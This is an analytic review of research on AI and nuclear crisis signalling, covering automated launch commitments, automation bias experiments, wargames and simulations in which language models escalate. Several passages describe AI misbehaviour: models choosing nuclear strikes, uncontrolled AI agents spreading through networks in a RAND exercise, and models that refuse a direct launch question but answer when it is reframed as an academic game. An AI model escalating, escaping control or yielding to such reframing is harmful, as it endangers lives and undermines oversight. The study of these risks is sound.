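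Even with the intelligence confirmation, the MPs seem not to have fully accepted the scenario. It described an automated system that was on and would launch when it detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Taken literally, this implies a chance of nuclear use close to 100%, but the MPs' average estimate was 39%. They may have expected an override or a failure, or doubted the intelligence. They would probably discount an unconfirmed announcement even more.

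Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target needn't be certain the system is real, because a reasonable non-zero probability could be enough to make it consider backing down. This is plausible given the stakes, but the experiments never varied that probability. If the effect on credibility were proportional to it, a government that thought the system was 25% likely to be real would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about 3 points instead of 12.3. The actual increase could be larger or smaller.

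The paper lists several things that might make a claim of automation more believable. A leader who is losing a war, or who doesn't trust his own military, has a clearer motive to automate. A public announcement puts his reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may support the claim. None of these is as convincing as the confirmation in the survey, so the 12.3 points are better read as the effect of a commitment the target already knows about than as the effect of announcing one.

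Schwartz and Horowitz call their effects "meaningful but modest" and firmly oppose building automated nuclear launch systems. A launch computer could malfunction, be hacked, or act too fast for anyone to correct it. Machine-learning systems would be especially hard to trust because their workings are opaque and there is little real data on nuclear war to train them on. Schwartz and Horowitz advise governments to prepare for an adversary that automates anyway, for instance by rehearsing responses and announcing in advance that they will impose sanctions on any state that builds such a system. They also want a binding ban, though they concede that compliance would be extremely hard to verify. A ban would go further than the public commitments to human control that the United States, China, Britain and France have made and Russia has not.

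### Reading an adversary with a machine's help

Computers also influence crises by advising the people who receive threats. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and didn't pass it up the chain of command. That year the Soviet Union also used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop*, officials mostly fed it data that fitted their existing fears. Its biased output contributed to a scare in which the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

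VRYAN was an early form of decision support, software that informs or advises a human who makes the final decision. Users of such software may accept its advice without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, or reject advice they should follow, which is called algorithm aversion. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as a civilian airliner.

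Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and they could keep their own or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things:

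- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing them
- whether its recommendation was right or wrong

Respondents with the least background in AI (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience) switched answers 20% of the time when the adviser was an AI. The rate was 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. The 16% figure is based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on the background measure, which runs from 0 to 1. The switching rate also doesn't measure bias on its own, since someone who moves from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well.

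People who had done badly in practice relied on the AI more. Those who got every practice round wrong switched answers over 25% of the time, while those who got every one right switched 18% of the time. The best performers also paid more attention to the AI's testing, switching about 20% of the time if it was fully tested and 16% if it wasn't.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful respondent could check the AI's answer against the picture.

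| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a predicted share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched after advice from a fully tested adviser, human or AI | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched after advice from an adviser still in testing, human or AI | 4.6% | 11.4% |

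The third row is the most useful for a decision-maker, because it estimates how often people go along with a machine when it is wrong. Cadets did so less than half as often as the public. They also responded to how well tested the adviser was, while the public barely did. (The switching rates in the last two rows come from the paper's comparison of treatments. Its summary tables give higher overall rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public.)

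Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The cadets answered in 2025 and the public in 2022, and experience with AI had spread in between. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is hardly better than guessing between two possible answers, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, though this can't account for every difference between American cadets and young people from nine countries.

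Kahn and colleagues also report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. These figures are probably misleading. The 236 cadets each faced five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of every nine, which would produce about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the published total of 516. That total therefore appears to include many rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a separate limitation, that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

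Judging an adversary's signal is harder than identifying a plane. If a foreign government says that an AI intrusion was an accident, and an official's software rates the statement as probably false, the official has no reference picture to compare the statement with. The task is closer to the experiment's harder rounds, in which a key feature of the plane was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their test of automation bias because respondents couldn't check the advice. The 8.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained official would accept a wrong reading of a rival's intentions.

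The cadets' attention to testing may not help much either. A developer can test an aircraft-recognition system on thousands of identified planes, but it can't do the same for a system that judges whether a nuclear threat is a bluff, because there have been few such threats and historians still argue about what the leaders intended. A label such as "extensively tested" would make a careful official trust the system more than the evidence justifies.

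A sincere and costly signal can therefore still fail if the receiver's software misreads it and the receiver doesn't overrule the software. A sender that knows which system the other side uses may also design its signals to suit that system. Neither experiment tests this, because the shapes of the planes weren't chosen to influence the person looking at them.

### Stakes, organisations and repetition

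The cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course for completing the survey, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. An MP risks nothing by saying in a questionnaire that Britain should cross a nuclear red line. Real danger could make people more cautious, or more determined not to give in, and researchers can't tell which from a survey.

Each respondent also answered alone. In a crisis over Estonia, a British prime minister would hear from intelligence officers, generals and allies who disagreed, and few of the 117 MPs would be in the room. Organisations can also create automation bias in people who wouldn't show it when acting alone. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The automated system made errors, but the organisation also habitually relied on the system's automatic settings. A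 cadet who is good at doubting a machine may later work under rules that discourage doubt.

The experiments also leave out the history that governments build up through repeated dealings. NATO could question Russia's claim of automation, probe it with a small move or offer a deal, and Russia could respond. If NATO caught Russia bluffing, it would be less likely to believe the next claim. The aircraft task gave respondents no such record to learn from, because the adviser was right in about half the rounds at random. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. An official who has seen a system get fifty routine judgements right may therefore be less ready than the cadets to question it in a crisis.

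## Wargames with human players

The MPs and cadets in the survey experiments each answered alone, and no opponent reacted to their answers. In a wargame, people take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis, argue about what to do and commit to moves. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, who designs such games, told The Record that hers resemble a National Security Council meeting more than miniature tanks on a map. She usually puts players in groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state.

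Researchers record the players' moves, ask for their reasons in surveys or written plans, and take notes on the discussion during the game and at the debriefing. A team may put its nuclear forces on alert as a threat, as a precaution or to prepare for an attack, and researchers can't tell which from the move alone.

A seminar game played only once can suggest possibilities, but it can't show what caused the outcome. If the players go to war, the cause could be the AI in the scenario, one stubborn player or the way the organiser wrote the briefing. To separate these, researchers run the same scenario many times, randomly vary one thing between runs and compare the results. They then have to stop players from changing how the crisis unfolds, or each team would soon face a different one. The games best at isolating causes therefore tend to lack a live opponent who could believe or disbelieve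 a signal.

In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns analysts not to reuse combat simulations to study deterrence or escalation, because those political questions depend on different information.

### Automation as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous military systems, in which players chose different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. A force that is allowed to fire without asking is harder to hold back, so giving it more autonomy makes it harder for that player to back down. The speed of these systems also led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, a side that automates to show resolve also becomes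 less able to notice when its rival is backing down.

The wargames also suggest that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that attackers expect a harsher response to killing a crew than to destroying a drone.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) found that players automated threats in a nuclear crisis too. They ran the same game with 580 people in 115 teams, in the United States, Norway, Thailand, Argentina and online. Each team played the cabinet of a state that had lost a region to an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, regardless of what the team had done in the first.

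Schneider and colleagues randomly varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that would probably stop its neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had one that could do the same to the team.

Some of the vulnerable teams responded with plans to give up central control of their weapons. One planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate against a nuclear attack, or even against a successful cyberattack on the command network, and to tell the neighbour about this policy. Another planned to announce that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, were authorised to launch automatically if it suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. That team put "announce" in quotation marks in its plan, so it may have intended a bluff. The Soviet Dead Hand system was based on similar reasoning.

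Players in two games, one conventional and one nuclear, used automation to make their threats look firmer. Schneider's teams had no live opponent playing the neighbouring state, so their plans show that people under pressure think of this signal, but not whether a rival would believe it.

### Secret advantages

Schneider and colleagues found that the teams with the cyberweapon were the more dangerous ones. Many scholars had instead expected a vulnerable state to strike first, before it lost the ability to strike. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario.

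| | Cyberweapon only | Cyberweapon and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used the supplied cyberweapon, second scenario | 82% | 92% | None supplied | None supplied |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

About 60% of players whose team had only the vulnerability said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. Some explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. At most ten teams launched nuclear attacks, so the gap between 21% and 11% depends on a few decisions.

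Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggression to overconfidence. This isn't obvious for the teams that had the weapon, because their briefing gave it a high probability of success. The teams without it are better evidence, because just over 30% of them included such an attack in their second-scenario plans even though they had been briefed that they had no access to the neighbour's network.

The cyberweapon was also hard to use as a signal. One team wanted to keep its attack secret while showing that it could defend itself, but these aims conflict. If the team announced the weapon in advance, the neighbour could look for the weakness and repair it, so the owner has a reason to use the weapon early rather than threaten with it. Another team planned to attack the command network first, then reveal what it had done and give the neighbour three hours to withdraw.

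In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack. Schneider and colleagues had deliberately made the cyberweapon very powerful. A real one would probably be weaker, because a state's command network usually has backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, so the results may apply best to states with such networks.

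### When players don't know the rival's AI

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a smaller experiment, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They had to defend an ally against a nuclear-armed rival that was scripted to escalate whatever the players did. One group's briefing included an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military, intelligence and foreign-policy work. The other group knew that the rival had AI, but not how much it had or how it used it.

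In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). Those who knew the rival's AI chose the mildest grade ten times, compared with four times in the other group. They expected the rival's software to detect faint signals. Those who didn't know the rival's AI preferred to probe the rival with grade 3 responses, which they chose 23 times, compared with 14 times in the informed group. Average severity didn't differ significantly between the groups, so this contrast is only suggestive.

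Players wanted more surveillance of the rival but also worried that its warning software might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. The informed group counted on diplomats to explain the deployment directly to the rival's leaders. The uninformed group put even more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out what the rival's AI was doing.

The groups differed more clearly in the third round, after the rival had struck airfields, ports and early-warning radars. The informed group chose limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out. In their discussions, players said they were signalling to the rival's algorithms as well as its leaders. The uninformed group hit significantly harder, but still without nuclear weapons, and called this "escalating to de-escalate". The two groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly.

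CSIS argues from the two groups' similar first-round choices that AI is not inherently escalatory. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it. With about 15 players in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. CSIS calls for more observations and for a version in which the rival has no AI.

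Uncertainty made these players more aggressive but made Schneider's vulnerable teams more cautious, probably because the two groups were uncertain about different things. A team that doubts its own weapons has a reason to avoid a fight, whereas one that doesn't understand its rival's systems may hit harder to make sure its message gets through, or to destroy weapons before the rival can use them. A government could therefore calm a rival by explaining how its own military uses AI. Leaving the rival unsure whether the rival's weapons are reliable would not make the government's intentions clearer.

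### Promises between developers and governments

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams of people compete to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team takes two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it may keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, partly by rolling dice.

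Most games had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so, and four were for groups at AI companies.

Company teams spent a lot of time telling both governments how much AI safety mattered. But they often neglected it in their own research until the end, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. The team playing Microsoft, for example, signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research was complete, then secretly advanced them anyway. Players routinely condemned their rivals in public while using underhand methods themselves.

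Teams playing American companies acted without telling their government much more often than teams playing Chinese companies did. Players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit together and plan as one side, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. Most players were in Europe or North America, so this may reflect how Westerners imagine China more than how Chinese developers treat their government.

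Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When teams reached one, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Governments often left negotiations until the last turn, when they rarely had time to find terms that suited both sides.

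In almost every game, the facilitator also asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many players knew about the risks and had discussed them throughout the game. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better. A promise to pause therefore seems easier to keep well before the most advanced AI is ready to deploy, when the team also gives up the least by pausing.

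Promises to other countries also failed because of American elections. When a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the new president's team often abandoned the previous strategy, and other governments could no longer rely on earlier agreements. This problem is real, but the games are poor evidence of how often it would occur, because dice decided the elections and even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

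In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Fear of such sabotage had not stopped the leader in these games, although Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to restrain a leading state. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that an agreement guaranteeing each country's autonomy after the race was critical, because without one the losing side might see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. They say they don't know what would stop a country from breaking such a guarantee once it had won.

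They also noticed that building up conventional military power could destabilise the game less than building up cyber power. They tentatively suggest that this is because states build up armies in public and cyber forces in secret. This fits Schneider's results, in which the most dangerous advantage was also one that a rival couldn't see.

The rules of Intelligence Rising encourage some of the dishonesty. A team can act in secret and has its own victory conditions, and the facilitator suggests cheating by asking "comply or cheat?" Near the end of the game, a team also has no later dealings to protect. The share of teams that cheated therefore does not predict how often real developers would. The refusals to delay deployment are harder to attribute to the rules, because the facilitator openly offered that option and a team only had to accept it, although waiting could still mean losing the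 game.

Three people designed the game, ran it and wrote down its lessons with a fourth author. They completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of their evidence comes from memory. They would probably remember a team that gave up victory for safety, but they might easily miscount something as common as deception.

### AI emergencies with officials at the table

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 participants play the US president's senior security advisers. They first learn of a massive cyberattack whose source nobody can identify. About a week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through networks around the world.

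Before they knew who was behind the attack, participants wanted different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many of these responses were incompatible. For example, a government that retaliates against China can hardly also ask China to help track down the agents. Participants therefore thought it was very important to identify the attacker quickly. They also recognised that to do this, the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks and possibly the expertise of AI developers.

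The organisers tell participants the truth after a week, whereas OpenAI took about two months to discover its agents' break-in in Australia. Being told removes much of the difficulty, as the confirmed intelligence did in the Estonia surveys. Nobody plays China or a developer, so participants don't have to persuade a suspicious government or find out whether a company is hiding something. Robot Insurgency shows what officials would want to know from a developer, but not whether they would get it or believe it.

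In Intelligence Rising, governments also lacked information about AI and struggled to keep up with the companies. But its designers had built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. RAND's exercise is better evidence because its participants identified the gap themselves when they tried to plan a response, although the scenario had given them an attack they couldn't attribute.

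Smith and colleagues also report that participants wanted a detailed plan ready before any such crisis, including ways to find compromised systems and shut them down, but thought the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. An early American warning might therefore contain little more than a statement that something was wrong. A threat to retaliate would be riskier, because the government might have to withdraw it after learning that the supposed attacker was innocent.

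*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of a RAND exercise with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and technical experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting CIGI report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare immediately but calls its findings preliminary.

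People from industry have played too. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. RAND's reports on individual scenarios summarise discussions across several sessions. They can list what participants agreed they needed, but tracing how one player came to doubt another's promise would require the transcripts.

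### What players have to lose

Players know that nobody will die. Schneider and colleagues argue that hours of discussion can still absorb them, and quote Schelling's recollection that participants in Cold War games began to treat the crisis as one that could be real. But one of their players reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons, which a cabinet would find much harder to do so quickly in a real crisis.

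Players in Intelligence Rising have little at stake, so the game leaves out most of the audience costs that might keep a real developer honest. It also leaves out most of the temptation to cheat, because a player who breaks a treaty gains nothing in real life from the powerful AI that cheating makes possible. It is unclear from the games alone whether players are therefore more or less likely than real developers to keep their promises.

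The choice of players may matter as much as the stakes. Of Schneider's 580 players, 71% were American, and many Intelligence Rising players came from circles already interested in AI risk. CSIS notes that experts are often wrong and may fail to foresee change, and it wants future games to include members of the public and more people from outside the United States. A Chinese official might interpret an American show of restraint differently than an American playing a Chinese official would.

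Researchers could learn more about credibility by combining the methods. They could give two live teams the same crisis many times, randomly vary whether one team can inspect the other's AI, and ask both teams after each message what they believe. The European Leadership Network, in *Play to Prevent*, wants governments and funders to support more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk. Full-scale games are expensive because they can take a year to plan and need a lot of experts' time. Using language models as players would be cheaper, but it only works if they behave enough like people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) tests this by comparing simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

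## Language models as crisis advisers in simulated escalation studies

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write replies to written instructions. Researchers put these models into simulated crises partly to see whether they could replace human players. The more urgent reason is that armed forces have begun testing them as aids to decision-making. If an official asks a model how to answer a rival's threat, the model's reply can influence both how the official interprets the threat and what signal the official sends back.

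In most of these studies, researchers assign the model a country, describe a crisis and offer a menu of moves. They rank the moves on an escalation ladder, which runs from concession to all-out war, and score the moves the model picks. Because a model's output is partly random, they repeat each run. They then change one thing, such as the model or the country, and compare the results. None of the studies below includes a human who could reject the model's advice.

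### Eight copies of one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions. It could make up to three moves and send any number of messages, publicly or to one other country. Another model then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, in three scenarios. One opened with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. The third was neutral, although some of the countries still had the goal of changing the world order.

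Each move earned points for its severity:

- -2 for de-escalation, such as opening peace talks
- 0 for keeping the status quo
- 4 for posturing
- 12 for non-violent escalation
- 28 for violent escalation
- 60 for nuclear escalation

A country's daily score is the total for its moves. The table gives results for the neutral scenario, with the score averaged over countries and days.

| Model | Violent moves per run | Nuclear moves per run | Average score |
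|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. In one simulation, it generated "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for a nuclear attack.

None of the five models' scores fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern for predicting these jumps.

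The scoring scheme explains some of this. A single nuclear strike by one of the eight countries adds 7.5 points to that day's average, enough to produce a sudden jump. The scale also gives escalation more weight than de-escalation. A country that uses all three moves to de-escalate scores only -6, and one non-violent escalation by another country offsets the scores of two such countries. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that about 60% of GPT-4's score came from posturing.

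The average escalation score also doesn't reliably show which model is most dangerous. GPT-4-Base made about 17 times as many nuclear moves as GPT-3.5 but had a slightly lower score. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score but still used nuclear weapons occasionally, while GPT-4 scored twice as high but took no violent actions. The counts of violent and nuclear moves are better evidence, and they show that two of the four models with safety training sometimes launched nuclear attacks when nobody had started a crisis.

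Developers have long since replaced all five models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, but those have been superseded too.

### The same crisis with human experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players, so their results can't show whether people would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* makes that comparison. It began with 107 national security experts and now includes 214, in 48 teams. In its scenario, an American carrier group faces a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of the advice, and it misfires, causing Chinese casualties. The team next plans a response to a China that wants either to escalate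 or to maintain the status quo.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each simulated whole teams of six, including their discussions, in 80 games. There were 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine, so the newer models resembled the experts less. (With only 48 human teams, some real differences may have gone undetected.)

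The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some respects. Before the misfire, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon for automated targeting. The clearest difference was in how long restraint lasted. Human teams that began with de-escalatory choices had a 65% chance of turning aggressive after the misfire, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 73% for GPT-4, though the gap between the humans and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. Early restraint was therefore a less reliable sign of later restraint when GPT-4o was playing than when humans were.

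The models were also bad at imitating different kinds of people. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" had no significant effect on what the team did. A government that wanted to know how a hawkish foreign cabinet would react to its warning would learn little from such a simulation. All three models are now obsolete, and *Human vs. Machine* predicted that more capable ones would produce better discussions.

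### Which country is asking

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions instead of a long simulation. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, had experts write 400 scenarios, split equally among escalation, intervention in other countries' affairs, cooperation and alliances. By substituting different countries into these scenarios, the team produced 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

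The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. By contrast, all seven models recommended cooperation to each of the five countries over 75% of the time.

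The response options also affected the recommendations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of three models that favoured force for the United States and Britain, but when it could also recommend threatening force, it mostly did that instead. A study that doesn't let a model recommend a signal can therefore make the model look more warlike than it is. However, only 51 of the scenarios had a third option, and Jensen and colleagues included cyber operations in this middle category, so some of the responses counted as threats were actually attacks.

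Newer models have since overtaken these seven, and the pattern by country has not carried over to them straightforwardly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 nuclear scenarios. In a crisis, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option least often for the United States, about 10% of the time, and most often for North Korea, at 31%. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the later result doesn't show that newer models have reversed the earlier bias.

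These differences may reflect each country's nuclear strategy rather than bias. Pakistan's strategy relies on threatening early nuclear use, so a good adviser might suggest early use more readily to Pakistan than to India. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers given to China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a declared policy is itself a signal that a rival may not believe. A model that assumes a government will follow its declared policy could give dangerously wrong advice about what that government will do.

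### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the earlier warnings were premature because users can control much of the escalation. They reran Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model, ten times for each change. One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

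| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for a strategy that balances goals against the risk of provoking adversaries | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

The last instruction also eliminated nuclear moves, although the unmodified model had made only about six such moves across ten runs. That instruction and the lowest temperature setting each cut violent escalation by more than 80%.

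These results are good evidence that the amount of escalation isn't a fixed property of a model. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) also supports this conclusion. In its three English-language geopolitical scenarios, models could negotiate, match the rival or escalate, and chose to escalate in only 1 of over 700 valid decisions. But Elbaum and Panter didn't eliminate the upward trend. By the final day, the average score was still 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction, and 11.1 without it.

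Elbaum and Panter call their experiment a "hard test" because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate faster than the ones Rivera and colleagues used. Mistral-7B doesn't seem to have done so, since its unmodified score of 6.37 was well below the 9.8 for GPT-4 and 20.9 for GPT-3.5 in the original study. It is still unknown whether the same few words would restrain a model that started at 20.9.

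A low escalation score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives good advice. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether countries achieved their goals, and that escalation is sometimes desirable. A model that gave in to every demand would get a very low score, but rivals would learn that threats work.

The instruction that helped most described the kind of answer the user wanted, so a user who wanted to look tough could presumably push the model toward escalation instead. The research summary was the only addition that mentioned signalling, and it had the smallest effect. It advised the model to plan military actions "with deliberate signaling in mind" and to explain new capabilities clearly. Its small effect may mean that the model couldn't apply the advice, or that a score based on the severity of moves doesn't capture better signalling.

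### Asking the same question again

An adviser whose advice varies at random is hard to use, even if that advice is moderate on average. For their 2026 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. The table shows the models' results on the escalation questions.

| Model | All five answers identical | Nuclear option in some answers but not others |
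|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An official who asked DeepSeek once could easily be advised to make a nuclear threat that the model would not have recommended a minute later. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent, and it recommended actually using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

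Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer the same questions, so it is unclear whether people would do better. They also kept the temperature at 1, though users can lower it. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) found that lowering the temperature reduced inconsistency in five older models but did not eliminate it. Shrivastava and colleagues used the crisis from *Human vs. Machine*, but let the models write their own advice instead of choosing from a menu. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). Even at a temperature of 0.2, the answers varied more than differences in phrasing alone would produce. At a temperature of zero, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning could still change the advice.

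Larger changes in wording can have surprising effects. In *Human vs. Machine*, the briefing listed the president's priorities as protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation, in that order. This list made GPT-3.5 *more* likely to recommend firing on Chinese vessels, perhaps because the first priority outweighed the third. The 2026 benchmark tested the effect of adding two sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. They raised the use of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and had no significant effect on the other five models.

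*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and a launch guarantees victory. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse an official who described the crisis differently.

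### Messages, threats and restraint

The scoring in most of these studies can't show whether a model is good at signalling. Rivera and colleagues let models send messages freely but treated messaging as a neutral action, so a threat and an apology seem to count the same. The CSIS benchmarks include threats but not private messages or requests for more information.

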